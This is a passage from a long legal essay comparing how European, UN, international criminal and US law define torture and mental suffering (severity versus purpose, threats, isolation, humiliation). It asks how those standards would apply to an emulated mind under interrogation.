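The minimum level of severity has fallen more clearly. Yildiz compares two complaints about overcrowding. In *B. v United Kingdom* (1981), a patient with paranoid schizophrenia complained about Broadmoor, a secure hospital. The European Commission of Human Rights accepted that "deplorable" overcrowding had lasted more than two years, but found no violation of Article 3. It thought the patient tended to exaggerate. Twenty years later, in *Dougoz v Greece*, the Court held that prolonged, severe overcrowding with nowhere to sleep did violate the article.

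In both of these cases the victim had lived in bad conditions for a long time, but in *Bouyid v Belgium* (2015) the treatment lasted about a second. Officers at a Brussels police station slapped two brothers, one of them a minor, once each on separate occasions. The Association for the Prevention of Torture reports that the officers had apparently lost their tempers after disrespectful or provocative behaviour. A chamber of the Court found no violation. Natasa Mavronicola's case note *Bouyid v Belgium* records that the Grand Chamber overruled the chamber by fourteen votes to three and held that the slaps were degrading.

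In passages reproduced in *This week in Strasbourg* (2015), a digest of the Court's judgments, the majority in *Bouyid* noted that the brothers had only minor injuries and had not shown serious physical or mental suffering. The treatment therefore could not be inhuman, let alone torture. The majority found it degrading because the brothers' conduct had not made force strictly necessary, and unnecessary force against a person under police control diminishes that person's dignity. The Court had stated this rule in *Selmouni* and earlier cases, but the victims in those cases had usually suffered a good deal as well. In *Bouyid* the majority relied on the harm to dignity without finding serious suffering. The legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2015) also points to the majority's remarks about the role of the face in social life, which help explain why a slap is more than a small blow.

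In their *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion*, Judges De Gaetano, Lemmens and Mahoney (2015) accepted that Belgium had failed to investigate properly, but disagreed with the majority that the slaps themselves violated Article 3. They thought the majority was imposing an unrealistic standard on the police and leaving the minimum level of severity with no real meaning. Their objection about severity has some merit, because if any unnecessary force against a detainee is a violation, judges no longer need to measure its severity. But the majority could reply that a prisoner is at the mercy of his guards, and that a rule with exceptions for mild violence would be hard to enforce.

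*Bouyid* would make the threshold for degrading treatment fairly easy to reach for an emulated mind held by a security service. The remarks about the face would not apply to a mind without even a simulated one, but the argument about dignity requires neither a face nor an injury. The guide adds that treatment can be degrading if it humiliates the victim in his own eyes, even when nobody else sees it. None of this brings the mind nearer to the torture threshold, because the Grand Chamber relied on dignity only to find degrading treatment and returned to suffering when it considered anything worse.

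### The position in 2026

On 9 July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had practised torture in occupied Ukraine as a coordinated state policy against civilians and prisoners of war. Ukraine's allegations included beatings, electric shocks, asphyxiation and mock executions. The Court also held that the use of rape as a weapon of war, described in the judgment's opening summary as "an act of extreme atrocity", amounted to torture.

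Acts like these would probably have been torture in 1978 too, so the case is weak evidence of where the threshold now lies. The Court's findings about bereaved families are more informative. Russia was also responsible for shooting down flight MH17, a civilian airliner, in 2014, and the Court found that the victims' families had endured "continuing profound suffering", which it classed as inhuman treatment. It reached the same finding for the families of people whom Russian forces had abducted or made to disappear. These relatives were not in custody or under interrogation, so their position differs from that of an emulated mind being questioned. But the Court can still describe mental suffering as profound without finding that it was torture.

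In December 2025 the Grand Chamber decided *Tsaava and Others v Georgia*, about a protest outside the Georgian parliament that police had broken up with rubber bullets. The European Court of Human Rights' *Unjustified use of force and rubber bullets in dispersal of protest* (2025), a press release, reports violations of the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment for 24 of the 26 applicants and does not list torture among the violations. The Court's *Article 3* page, which lists new cases for the guide, does not mention torture in any of its one-line summaries for 2026. That is weak evidence, since such summaries mostly describe the facts and leave out how the Court classified them. These sources give no sign that the threshold has fallen again recently.

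### Is a moving threshold unfair, and does it cheapen the word?

If judges can reclassify old conduct by appealing to present-day conditions, governments cannot know in advance what counts as torture. For example, French officers beat Selmouni in 1991, and the Court judged their conduct by a standard it announced in 1999. The Court answered this concern in its passage on rising standards, where it explained why the threshold may move and warned states that it will, but it did not say how far or when.

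The unfairness to France was small, however. Beating a prisoner violated Article 3 whichever label the Court used, so nobody could have relied on its being lawful. The Court also ruled only on the state's responsibility and left the officers' guilt to the French courts. Unpredictability would matter much more in a criminal trial, where a defendant faces a heavier sentence if the judges call his acts torture. Old judgments also stand, since the Court refused in 2018 to reopen the Northern Ireland case on the basis of its newer law.

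The other worry is that "torture" will lose its force if courts use the word too freely. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice made this argument in 1978, about "inhuman" as well, and it returned with *Bouyid*. A University of Birmingham commentary suggests that the disagreement in that case rested on the idea that an absolute wrong must also be exceptional. If a slap breaches the same article as the rack, people may take the article less seriously, or governments may try to narrow it.

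Governments may be trying to constrain Article 3. *Symposium Introduction* (Mavronicola, 2026) opened a series of posts on the article ahead of the Chișinău Declaration, a political statement about how the Court handles migration cases. In the same series, collected on Strasbourg Observers' *Article 3 ECHR* page, Rishika Sahgal noted growing talk of a need to "constrain" the article. But her post was about the destruction of homes, and another was about prison conditions. The Court usually deals with both as inhuman or degrading treatment, so the pressure seems to be on the threshold for that category, and it would be hard to attribute it to overly broad use of the word "torture".

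The Court has been careful with the word "torture". In *Selmouni* it kept the language of special stigma and found the violence "particularly serious and cruel" before calling it torture. In *Bouyid* it lowered the minimum severity for a breach of Article 3 but, in the same passage, ruled out inhuman treatment and torture. Under a fixed threshold, officials could also escape a finding of torture by designing new methods that cause great suffering but resemble nothing in the old cases. Almost anything done to an emulated mind would be a new method. The living-instrument principle would allow judges to call it torture without a precedent, provided they were satisfied the suffering was severe.

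## Is it the degree of suffering that separates torture from other ill-treatment?

The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes torture from inhuman treatment mainly by how intensely the victim suffered. Lawyers disagree about whether the Convention Against Torture draws the line in the same way. On the severity view, torture causes worse suffering than other ill-treatment. On the purpose view, torture must cause severe suffering, but inhuman treatment can cause just as much. Torture differs, on this view, because someone deliberately uses the suffering to achieve something, against a victim who is powerless to escape or resist.

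Both sides accept the definition in Article 1 of the treaty, so they agree that torture must be deliberate, purposeful and severe. They disagree about how severe the suffering must be. If torture is a higher grade of suffering, a court must find worse suffering than it would for inhuman treatment. Otherwise, the same suffering can count as either. If purpose separates the two, the European Court's 1978 ruling that the five techniques were not torture is very hard to defend, since the Court accepted that the suffering was intense and that the police wanted information.

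### Evidence that torture means worse suffering

The best-known evidence for the severity view is the 1975 UN declaration, which called torture an "aggravated and deliberate form" of other ill-treatment. The Convention's drafters started from that declaration, so they probably had the same idea in mind. The US Department of Justice's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), a legal opinion on the American torture statute, collects much of the other evidence. Herman Burgers and Hans Danelius, who wrote a 1988 handbook on the treaty, thought Article 16 implied that torture is the gravest form of ill-treatment. That article covers acts "which do not amount to torture", and the words "amount to" suggest a scale with torture at the top.

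Another argument is that the label "torture" should be reserved for the worst acts because it brings heavier legal duties. The treaty's express duty to extradite or prosecute covers only torture. When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1990, its Foreign Relations Committee explained that people do not condemn lesser forms of ill-treatment universally enough to justify such severe legal consequences.

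None of this is decisive. The word "aggravated" does not specify what has to be worse. A robbery is aggravated if the robber carries a gun, even if nobody gets hurt. The UN Human Rights Council's 2020 report interprets the word as describing a worse wrong, not necessarily worse pain. The Convention's drafters also left the "aggravated" sentence out of Article 1. Article 16 refers to acts that do not amount to torture "as defined in article 1", and that definition has several elements. An act can fall short because it hurts less or because it was not done for a purpose. The argument from consequences also supports a distinction based on purpose, since criminal law often punishes deliberate harm more heavily than careless harm that hurts just as much.

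Casey-Maslen records that the original Swedish and Dutch draft of the 1975 declaration already named two purposes: obtaining information or a confession, and punishing someone for a crime. The drafting record therefore supports a definition in which severity and purpose both matter, but it doesn't clearly show which matters more.

### The 2002 memorandum and organ failure

In August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law, took the severity view to an extreme in an opinion for the White House on interrogations outside the United States. The opinion, the US Department of Justice's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), concluded that physical pain is torture only if it is as intense as the pain of serious physical injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". It applied a separate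 test to purely mental suffering, drawn from the torture statute's definition.

The torture statute does not define "severe", and dictionaries offered only general phrases such as "hard to endure", so the lawyers looked for "severe pain" elsewhere in federal law. They found it in statutes about health benefits. Under those statutes, a patient has an emergency medical condition if he has acute symptoms, "including severe pain", that would lead a sensible layperson to expect serious harm without immediate treatment. Serious harm means serious danger to the patient's health, serious impairment of bodily functions or serious dysfunction of an organ. The lawyers inferred that "severe pain" must be the level of pain that accompanies such damage, which they restated as death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function.

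This argument confuses a warning sign with a measurement. Someone with bad stomach pain should go to hospital because the cause might be a burst appendix, but that does not show how much pain a dying person feels. A person can have kidney failure with little pain, or die without any. The lawyers also made the standard stricter when they restated the harm as organ failure and permanent damage. The definition they quoted covers serious dysfunction of an organ, which is less than failure, and does not require permanent damage. Even without these mistakes, a law about who qualifies for emergency treatment would be a poor guide to what an interrogator may do.

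The memorandum leaked to the press in June 2004, and the US Department of Justice announced that month that it was withdrawing it. In its replacement opinion of 30 December, the Department pointed out that the health statutes do not define "severe pain" even for their own purposes. They treat it only as a possible sign of a condition that could lead to death or organ failure if untreated. The Department also rejected the 2002 claim that "severe" means much the same as "excruciating and agonizing". The Reagan administration had proposed that phrase when it sent the treaty to the Senate, but critics thought it set too high a threshold, and the Senate did not adopt it.

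With the withdrawal, the Department dropped the organ-failure benchmark but stood by the advice it had already given. The 2004 lawyers kept the severity view and still described torture as an extreme form of cruel treatment. They added in a footnote that they had reviewed the Office's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe any of the conclusions would be different under the new standard.

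The European Court holds a version of the severity view without any such benchmark, so it would be unfair to blame the view in general for the memorandum. But the memorandum shows a weakness in the view. Suffering has no natural unit, so a government that wants a high threshold can choose a benchmark that suits it.

### The case for purpose and powerlessness

Manfred Nowak, the UN Special Rapporteur on torture from 2004 to 2010, is the best-known defender of the purpose view. In his first report to the UN Commission on Human Rights, he argued that ill-treatment becomes torture because of the perpetrator's purpose and the victim's powerlessness, not because it causes more suffering. Later Rapporteurs have kept this position, and the 2020 report adds the perpetrator's intention as a criterion.

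Nowak's reasoning drew partly on police work. Officers may lawfully use proportionate force to arrest someone or stop a riot, but disproportionate force may be cruel or inhuman. Once the person is in handcuffs or a cell, he cannot fight back or run away, so officers can no longer justify force in this way. If they then hurt him to get a confession, they are exploiting their control over him. This explains why torture seems worse than a brutal arrest, even when the arrest leaves worse injuries.

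Article 1 does not mention powerlessness, but according to the UN Human Rights Council's report, the purposes in the article presuppose a victim who is detained or otherwise under the perpetrator's power or control. For example, it is difficult to force a confession from a victim who is free to leave. The American torture statute explicitly requires the victim to be within the offender's "custody or physical control".

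Another worry is that hardly anything would be left for the lesser category, because the list of purposes is so broad that almost any official who deliberately causes a prisoner severe suffering will have one of them. I do not find this a strong objection, because a large share of real cases would still fall in the lesser category. These include excessive force outside custody, dreadful prison conditions that nobody intended, and deliberate abuse that is not severe.

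Sadism is a harder problem for the strict purpose view. Casey-Maslen describes torture as "purposive pain, not the agony that is wrought on another by a sadist". On the strict view, a guard who burns a prisoner purely for his own pleasure has not tortured him, although the prisoner suffers just as much and the guard hardly seems less guilty. But according to case law collected by the Case Matrix Network, which publishes digests on international crimes, severe suffering inflicted by an official should only exceptionally fall outside the definition because his reasons were purely private. A guard who burns a prisoner for fun usually also intimidates him, which is one of the listed purposes.

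### The Committee's middle position

The UN Committee against Torture accepts part of each view. The final text of its General Comment No. 2 (January 2008) states that ill-treatment "may differ in the severity of pain and suffering" compared with torture and does not require proof of a prohibited purpose.

In an advance draft from November 2007, the UN Committee against Torture wrote instead that ill-treatment "differs" in severity and "may not" require proof of purpose. The draft thus treated lesser severity as a fixed feature of ill-treatment and left the role of purpose uncertain. In the final text, a difference in severity is only possible, and ill-treatment clearly needs no purpose. The Committee gave no reason for the change, so any conclusions drawn from it should be cautious, but the later wording is the one the Committee adopted.

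Under the treaty's final wording, an act can be ill-treatment without being torture in at least two ways. It can cause less suffering than Article 1 requires, or it can cause as much suffering as torture but lack a prohibited purpose. Degree of suffering therefore does not separate the two in every case. I think this is the best reading of the treaty, because Article 16 refers back to the whole definition in Article 1 and not just to the word "severe". It is also closer to Nowak's view than to the European Court's.

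But unlike Nowak, the Committee did not say that severity is irrelevant above a certain minimum, or make powerlessness part of the definition. A state could accept the entire general comment and still argue that particular treatment was purposeful but not painful enough to be torture.

### How the criminal courts draw the line

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried individuals for torture as a war crime and a crime against humanity, so its judges had to say what prosecutors needed to prove. Several of its judgments support the severity view. In *Delalić* (1998), the trial judges described inhuman treatment as causing serious suffering that "falls short of" the severe suffering required for torture. According to the Case Matrix Network, the judges in *Naletilić* followed the earlier *Kvočka* judgment in holding that cruel and inhuman treatment require less suffering than torture.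 But according to a passage that the Case Matrix Network quotes alongside *Kvočka*, no precise threshold "has been delineated".

Other judgments gave purpose a larger role. *Kunarac* (2002) concerned Bosnian Serb soldiers who had raped women and girls in the town of Foča. The appeal judges held that a person can be convicted of both rape and torture for the same act, because each crime has an element that the other lacks. For torture, that element is a prohibited purpose, according to the Case Matrix Network. The judges also held that one prohibited purpose is enough, even if the perpetrator had a sexual motive as well. The IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work, reproduces this passage in *Subjective Elements*. *Kunarac* is only indirect evidence here, since the judges were comparing torture with rape, not with inhuman treatment.

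*Krnojelac*, decided the same year, bears more directly on the question. The defendant had run a prison in Foča where guards beat detainees. The trial judges said that both the purpose and the seriousness of the attack distinguish torture from other mistreatment, and that without a prohibited purpose even very severe pain is not torture. Under this view, which is close to the Committee's, an arbitrary beating could be cruel treatment but not torture, however much it hurt.

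Radoslav Brđanin, a Bosnian Serb politician, relied on the 2002 memorandum in his appeal to the tribunal, arguing that torture requires extreme pain. In 2007 the appeal judges rejected this argument, and with it the memorandum's organ-failure standard. They held that physical pain can amount to torture even if it is not of the kind that accompanies serious injury. The ruling is compatible with the severity view, because the degree of suffering could still separate torture from other ill-treatment at a lower threshold.

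The rules of the International Criminal Court favour the purpose view more clearly. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the court, and its member states later adopted the Elements of Crimes, a list of what prosecutors must prove. As war crimes, torture and inhuman treatment both require "severe physical or mental pain or suffering", and they differ only in that torture also requires a purpose. For torture as a crime against humanity, prosecutors do not have to prove any purpose, but the victim must have been in the perpetrator's custody or under his control, a condition very like powerlessness.

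These rules show that the purpose view is workable, since states have already written it into law for the war crimes of torture and inhuman treatment. However, the rules do not amend the Convention Against Torture, and a criminal court has different reasons for wanting clear definitions.

### The same suffering from neglect and from interrogation

Suppose a prisoner needs daily medicine for a severe panic disorder. A clerk loses his prescription, nobody checks on him, and he spends three days in almost constant terror. Now suppose interrogators withhold the medicine for three days and promise to return it once he signs a confession. Assume he suffers severely, and equally, in both cases.

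The neglect is not torture on either view, because Article 1 requires someone to inflict the suffering deliberately. It could well be other ill-treatment, which needs no purpose. If the guards knew about his condition and did not care, they might have the necessary intention, since the 2020 report treats suffering as intentional when it is a foreseeable result of purposeful conduct. They would still lack a prohibited purpose.

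The interrogators' conduct is torture on the purpose view. They deliberately caused severe suffering to get a confession, and the prisoner could not leave or get the medicine elsewhere. Withholding the medicine counts because it was a purposeful omission. On the severity view, their conduct is torture only if three days of terror are worse than the suffering that courts would class as merely inhuman.

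The prisoner suffered equally in both cases, so severity cannot explain why the interrogators may be torturers and the clerk is not. A defender of the severity view could reply that nobody claims severity is the only difference, and that the European Court said only that the distinction derives "principally" from it. The defender could also call equal suffering an artificial assumption. A man who knows that his captors are making him suffer on purpose, and that he could end it by signing, will probably feel fear and humiliation that the clerk's victim does not. This is a good point about real prisons, but it makes purpose important because it tends to increase suffering, so it does not help with a case where the suffering is the same.

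The two views lead to different legal results if the interrogators stop after one night. Suppose the prisoner's panic was severe but no worse than the suffering in many cases of inhuman treatment. On the purpose view, he has still been tortured, because he met the minimum of severe suffering and the other elements of torture are present. On the severity view, the interrogators treated him inhumanly but did not torture him, so the express duty to extradite or prosecute them does not apply.

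### When suffering is hard to measure

Under the severity view, a court has to compare how badly the victim suffered with how badly people suffer under inhuman treatment, and decide whether the victim's suffering was sufficiently worse. Under the purpose view, the court still has to find that the suffering was severe, but it does not need to determine how far the suffering exceeded that threshold.

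Suppose suffering runs from 0 to 100, severe suffering starts at 50, and the severity view reserves "torture" for anything above 80. Experts examine an emulated mind that officers have terrified into confessing, and they can say only that its suffering was somewhere between 60 and 90. On the purpose view that is enough, since the whole range is above 50. On the severity view the court cannot find torture, because the suffering may have been below 80, and more certainty about the officers' motives would not help. In reality no such scale exists, which makes the comparison even harder.

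In a 2017 dissertation on interrogation cases, Muntean found that severity prevails over purpose and intention in the definition of torture, and that judges have assessed severity largely by the number and gravity of the injuries or the number of acts. A mind without a body has no such injuries to count. A judge could still count the officers' acts, but their number is weak evidence of how much each one hurt.

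Human suffering is not objectively measurable either. The US Department of Justice's 2004 opinion quotes a pain specialist, Dennis Turk, who wrote that doctors cannot quantify pain objectively and must rely on what patients say and do. An emulated mind could also describe its suffering and behave like someone in distress, so its suffering is not obviously harder to assess than a human patient's. But judges have long experience of interpreting human reports and none of interpreting those of an emulated mind. That may leave them with a wide range of estimates, which would hinder comparing degrees of suffering much more than deciding whether suffering reaches a minimum level.

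The other elements of the purpose view would be easier to prove. The officers' questions and threats would show that they wanted a confession. A mind that runs on a security service's computers and cannot copy itself elsewhere or switch itself off is almost completely powerless.

The purpose view still requires proof of severe suffering. If the officers could plausibly argue that the mind barely suffered, the case would fail on either view. The IRMCT's *Requirement of Pain and Suffering* records that the appeal judges in *Kunarac* sometimes did without medical evidence, because they held that rape by its nature implies severe pain or suffering. A court might try to infer an emulated mind's suffering from its treatment in the same way, but this would work only if the court had good reason to think that terror affects such a mind as it affects a human.

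## When have courts called mental suffering alone torture?

International courts agree that mental suffering can be torture without any physical pain, but they have rarely had to decide a case on that basis. In most of the leading decisions, the torturers also hurt the victim's body. *Maritza Urrutia v Guatemala* (2003) comes closest to purely mental torture. The captors did not beat the prisoner, but they kept her hooded and handcuffed and prevented her from sleeping. In *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), the only proven abuse was a threat, and the European Court of Human Rights called it inhuman treatment rather than torture.

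The idea goes back at least to the *Greek case* (1969), in which the European Commission of Human Rights used the term "non-physical torture" for causing mental suffering by putting someone in a state of anguish and stress without assaulting his body. But the practice the Commission found in Athens consisted mostly of severe beatings, often on the soles of the feet, so the Commission never had to decide when anguish alone is bad enough to count as torture.

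Later cases leave much the same gap. They are easier to compare by what made the victims suffer and whether that depended on having a body.

### Fear of pain

In December 1977 about fifteen armed men seized Miguel Angel Estrella, an Argentine concert pianist, at his home in Montevideo, Uruguay. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Miguel Angel Estrella v. Uruguay* (1983) reproduces his account. His interrogators wanted him to confess to subversion, and they concentrated on his hands. For hours they put him through a mock amputation with an electric saw, and they told him he would end up like Victor Jara, a Chilean singer and guitarist who had died in 1973 with his hands smashed.

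The Human Rights Committee is the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that also forbids torture. It concluded that Estrella had suffered "severe physical and psychological torture" and specifically mentioned the saw. Nobody disputed the facts, because Uruguay had refused to answer the substance of his complaint, arguing that he had left the country.

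The threat was plainly designed to frighten a pianist. But the same men also gave Estrella electric shocks, beat him, hung him up by his hands and held him under water until he nearly suffocated. He lost feeling in his arms and hands for eleven months. The Committee made a single finding of torture for all of this, so the case does not establish that the mock amputation would have amounted to torture on its own.

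*Tibi v Ecuador* (2004) has the same limitation. Police arrested Daniel Tibi, a Frenchman, on the word of one suspect in a cocaine case, and he spent more than two years in detention. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights, stated that threats and a real danger of physical injury can cause enough anguish to be psychological torture. Tibi had received threats and feared for his life, but prison guards had also punched him, burned his legs with cigarettes and given him electric shocks in at least seven sessions to make him incriminate himself. The court found that the threats and violence together were torture. It stated the principle about threats clearly but did not need it to reach this result.

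*Gäfgen* is a much better test. Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, killed an eleven-year-old boy and then collected a ransom from the parents as if their son were still alive. After his arrest, he told the police that other kidnappers were holding the boy. The next morning, 1 October 2002, the deputy chief of police ordered an officer to threaten him with considerable pain. The officer told Gäfgen that a specially trained colleague was on his way by helicopter and would inflict intolerable pain without leaving traces. About ten minutes later, Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body.

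Gäfgen also said that the officer had hit him and threatened him with sexual abuse. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights did not consider these claims proved beyond reasonable doubt, so it assessed only the threat of pain.

In *Campbell and Cosans v United Kingdom* (1982), a case about corporal punishment in Scottish schools, the Court accepted that a sufficiently real and immediate threat could breach Article 3. In *Gäfgen* it added that a threat of torture can itself amount to torture, because torture covers mental suffering as well as physical pain. Whether a threat does so depends on all the circumstances, notably how much pressure the officials exerted and how intensely the victim suffered.

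Several circumstances pointed towards torture. The deputy chief had planned the threat to extract information, and he insisted on it after his subordinates objected. Gäfgen was apparently in handcuffs, and the judges accepted that he had felt "considerable fear, anguish and mental suffering". But the interrogation under threat lasted only about ten minutes, and Gäfgen produced no medical evidence of long-term psychological harm. The Grand Chamber contrasted his treatment with unnamed cases in which it had found torture, and concluded that his treatment was not cruel enough to qualify.

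In *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights*, Oette criticised the judges for considering the lack of lasting psychological effects. He had advised the Redress Trust, a human rights organisation that intervened in the case. His criticism is fair. A person can be terrified for ten minutes and recover, so the absence of later illness is weak evidence that he did not suffer badly, even though its presence would be good evidence that he did. But the Grand Chamber did not make lasting harm a requirement, and the short duration alone could explain the outcome.

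The officers' motive may have mattered too. They believed they were saving a child. The judges emphasised that this could not justify the threat, but they listed the tense atmosphere and the pressure on the police among the circumstances relevant to classifying it. If the threat had lasted for days and the officers had merely wanted a conviction, the judges might well have classified it as torture.

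All three men feared physical harm, but Gäfgen suffered because he expected the police to hurt him, not because he was in pain. An emulated mind could suffer in the same way if it believed that its captors could cause it pain. A court might hesitate if the threatened pain was impossible, although someone who believes an empty threat can be just as frightened.

### Fear of death

In *Al Nashiri v Poland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights considered mock executions. The CIA suspected Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi national, of organising the bombing of the American warship USS *Cole*, and held him in a secret prison in Poland from December 2002 to June 2003. An interrogator racked an unloaded handgun close to his head. Another time, the interrogator ran a power drill while al-Nashiri stood naked and hooded. His captors also threatened to bring in his family and forced him into painful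 stress positions.

The Court found that this was torture and that Poland was responsible because it had knowingly assisted the CIA's operation. The gun and the drill left no injury, so the mock executions contributed to the finding mainly through the terror they caused. But the judges assessed the treatment as a whole, including the stress positions, and did not say whether the mock executions alone would have been torture.

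Maritza Urrutia's captors used fewer physically painful methods. On 23 July 1992, during Guatemala's civil war, three armed men abducted her in Guatemala City. Military intelligence wanted information about her and her former husband's links to a guerrilla group. Her captors held her for eight days in a secret detention centre, hooded and handcuffed to a bed, with the light on and the radio at full volume so that she could not sleep. They threatened to torture her and to kill her or her relatives, and repeatedly told her that she would never see her son again. They showed her photographs of guerrillas who had been tortured and killed, and said that her family would find her in the same condition.

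Urrutia's lawyers accepted that nobody had physically attacked her. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights nevertheless found that the soldiers had committed "mental violence" by deliberately exposing her to intense suffering and anguish. It held that their acts, which they had planned to obliterate her personality and demoralise her, were a form of mental torture. In a separate opinion, one of the judges pointed out that the court had already addressed psychological torture in *Cantoral Benavides v Peru* (2000).

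By contrast, in *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978) the European Court refused to call the five techniques torture, although they also included hooding, noise and loss of sleep. Unlike the fourteen men in that case, Urrutia did not have to stand against a wall for hours, but her captors threatened her with death and the loss of her son. The Inter-American judges did not compare her suffering with the men's, though one could argue that hers was worse.

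They did not need to, because their regional treaty defines torture differently. Article 2 of the Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture covers physical or mental suffering inflicted for a purpose, and omits the word "severe". It also covers methods meant to obliterate the victim's personality or diminish his capacities, even if they cause no pain or anguish. The judges also quoted the UN definition, but their conclusion about Urrutia's personality closely follows the regional one.

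Guatemala had acknowledged responsibility and made no specific argument about Maritza Urrutia's treatment, so the judges heard no case against calling it torture. For both reasons, *Maritza Urrutia* is good authority that torture does not require a beating, but weaker authority on how severe mental suffering must be to count as torture under the European Convention or the Convention Against Torture.

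Urrutia's body was involved, since handcuffs confined it and noise and light kept her awake. But the judges focused on what the soldiers were doing to her mind, and their reasoning would also apply to a mind without a body.

### Isolation and humiliation

The Inter-American Court treated Urrutia's detention conditions separately from the mental torture, though the facts overlapped. It repeated its earlier view that prolonged isolation is "in itself" harmful enough to be cruel and inhuman treatment, because it damages a person's psychological integrity. Judges can infer cruel and inhuman treatment, though not torture, from solitary confinement without other evidence, so it is comparatively easy to prove.

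The main international standard on solitary confinement is the Nelson Mandela Rules, the UN's minimum rules for the treatment of prisoners, revised in 2015. They define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and they prohibit "prolonged" solitary confinement, which lasts more than 15 consecutive days. Juan Méndez, then the UN Special Rapporteur on torture, proposed the 15-day limit in 2011 because research suggested that some of the psychological damage could become irreversible at about that point.

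The UN's minimum rules for prisoners, which are not a treaty, limit solitary confinement to 15 days. The limit matters mainly because Article 1 of the Convention Against Torture excludes suffering that arises from lawful sanctions. In the UN Human Rights Council's 2020 report, the Rapporteur argued that a sanction is lawful only if it is consistent with the minimum rules. On this view, a state could not use its own prison law to defend prolonged solitary confinement. A victim would still have to prove severe suffering and the other elements of torture, so a prisoner does not automatically become a torture victim on the sixteenth day. A shorter period can also be unlawful for other reasons.

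The European Court of Human Rights is more tolerant of isolation. In *Ramirez Sanchez v France* (2006), the Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 3 although the French authorities had kept a convicted terrorist, known as Carlos the Jackal, in solitary confinement for about eight years. He could still see his lawyers, read newspapers and watch television. The judges accepted that complete sensory isolation combined with total social isolation can destroy the personality, but classed that as inhuman treatment rather than torture. They were concerned about the loss of sensation and company, which an emulated mind could suffer without being shut in a cell, and probably more completely than any prisoner.

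Humiliation has even less support as a basis for finding torture. The European Court normally classifies it as degrading treatment. The Court did find torture in *Selmouni v France* (1999) and *El-Masri v the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012), but in both cases the humiliation came with physical force.

Urrutia's captors humiliated her in a way that barely involved her body. They gave her clothes, make-up and a script, and filmed her thanking those who had helped her to leave the guerrillas and urging her former comrades to stop fighting. Two television programmes broadcast the film, and after her release she had to confirm it at a press conference, under threat of death. The harm lay in making her denounce her own side in public, and captors could force an emulated mind to do the same. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights included the film among the facts it considered when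 deciding whether her treatment was torture, but it never considered the film separately from the threats that made her cooperate.

### Harm to other people

Interrogators can also make a prisoner suffer by threatening someone else. Urrutia's captors used photographs of her son and her mother, and al-Nashiri's captors threatened his family. In *Akkoç v Turkey* (2000), police threatened to ill-treat a detained woman's children, gave her electric shocks and hit her on the head. The European Court found that they had tortured her. The Redress Trust cited the case in *Gäfgen* to argue that torture does not require physical injury. The case supports counting such threats towards a finding of torture, but because the police also used physical violence, it does not establish that threats alone are enough.

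Relatives of people the state has disappeared often suffer without any officer touching or threatening them. In *Almeida de Quinteros and Quinteros Almeida v. Uruguay* (1983), a mother whose daughter had disappeared after soldiers seized her in 1976 complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that she herself had also suffered psychological torture. The Committee recognised her anguish and the continuing uncertainty about her daughter's fate, and held that Uruguay had violated her rights under Article 7 of the Covenant too. But that article covers both torture and other ill-treatment, and the Committee did not say that she had been tortured.

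The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar approach. In *Kurt v Turkey* (1998) it found a violation of Article 3 because the authorities had ignored a mother's anguish about her missing son. In *Çakıcı v Turkey* (1999) it said that relatives do not automatically qualify as victims. Judges must consider how close they were to the missing person, whether they saw what happened, how they tried to find out more and, above all, how the authorities responded. Lawyers for Urrutia's family argued that her abduction had been psychological torture for her relatives too, but the judges in her case considered the family's anguish only when awarding reparations.

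Of the victims in the case law, these relatives come closest to suffering with no bodily element. They suffered because of what they knew and did not know, not because anyone had confined them or threatened to hurt them. The courts readily recognised this as a serious violation but did not call it torture.

The decisions about relatives of disappeared people leave open whether suffering without a bodily element can be severe enough for torture. Officials who conceal a disappearance usually want to hide a crime, and the family's grief is a side effect, so the purpose that torture requires is often missing. Relatives are also not normally in the perpetrators' power. If officers told a mother in their custody that they would reveal where her son was buried only if she signed a confession, her suffering might be no worse than that of other relatives, but the officers would be using it to coerce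 her. The decisions about relatives do not settle how a court would classify the officers' conduct.

An emulated mind under interrogation would be in this woman's position in the relevant respects, since its captors would control it and deliberately cause its distress. No decision discussed here involves purposeful interrogation, complete powerlessness and suffering with no bodily element all at once. The law recognises each of these elements, but applying it to all three together would go further than these cases.

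### The American definition of mental torture

A prosecutor in the United States would find that step much harder. The American torture statute, at section 2340 of Title 18 of the US Code, defines severe mental pain or suffering as "prolonged mental harm" that results from one of four causes:

- an official deliberately inflicts severe physical pain or suffering, or threatens to;
- he uses mind-altering substances or other procedures calculated to disrupt the senses or the personality profoundly, or threatens to;
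- he threatens the victim with imminent death;
- he threatens that another person will imminently suffer death, severe physical pain or those same substances or procedures.

The United States adopted this wording as an "understanding" of the definition when it ratified the Convention Against Torture. The Rapporteur wrote in the UN Human Rights Council's 2020 report that the wording was meant to ban some of the interrogation methods the CIA developed during the Cold War, but also to narrow the treaty's definition.

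Under this statute, the threat against Gäfgen would satisfy the first listed cause, but it could not be torture without evidence of prolonged harm. Claims by relatives of the disappeared would normally fail because no listed cause covers their uncertainty and grief. Months of isolation would count only if a prosecutor could prove that it was calculated to disrupt the prisoner's senses or personality and that it caused prolonged harm. The statute does not define "prolonged", but the Justice Department's 2002 memorandum suggested months or even years.

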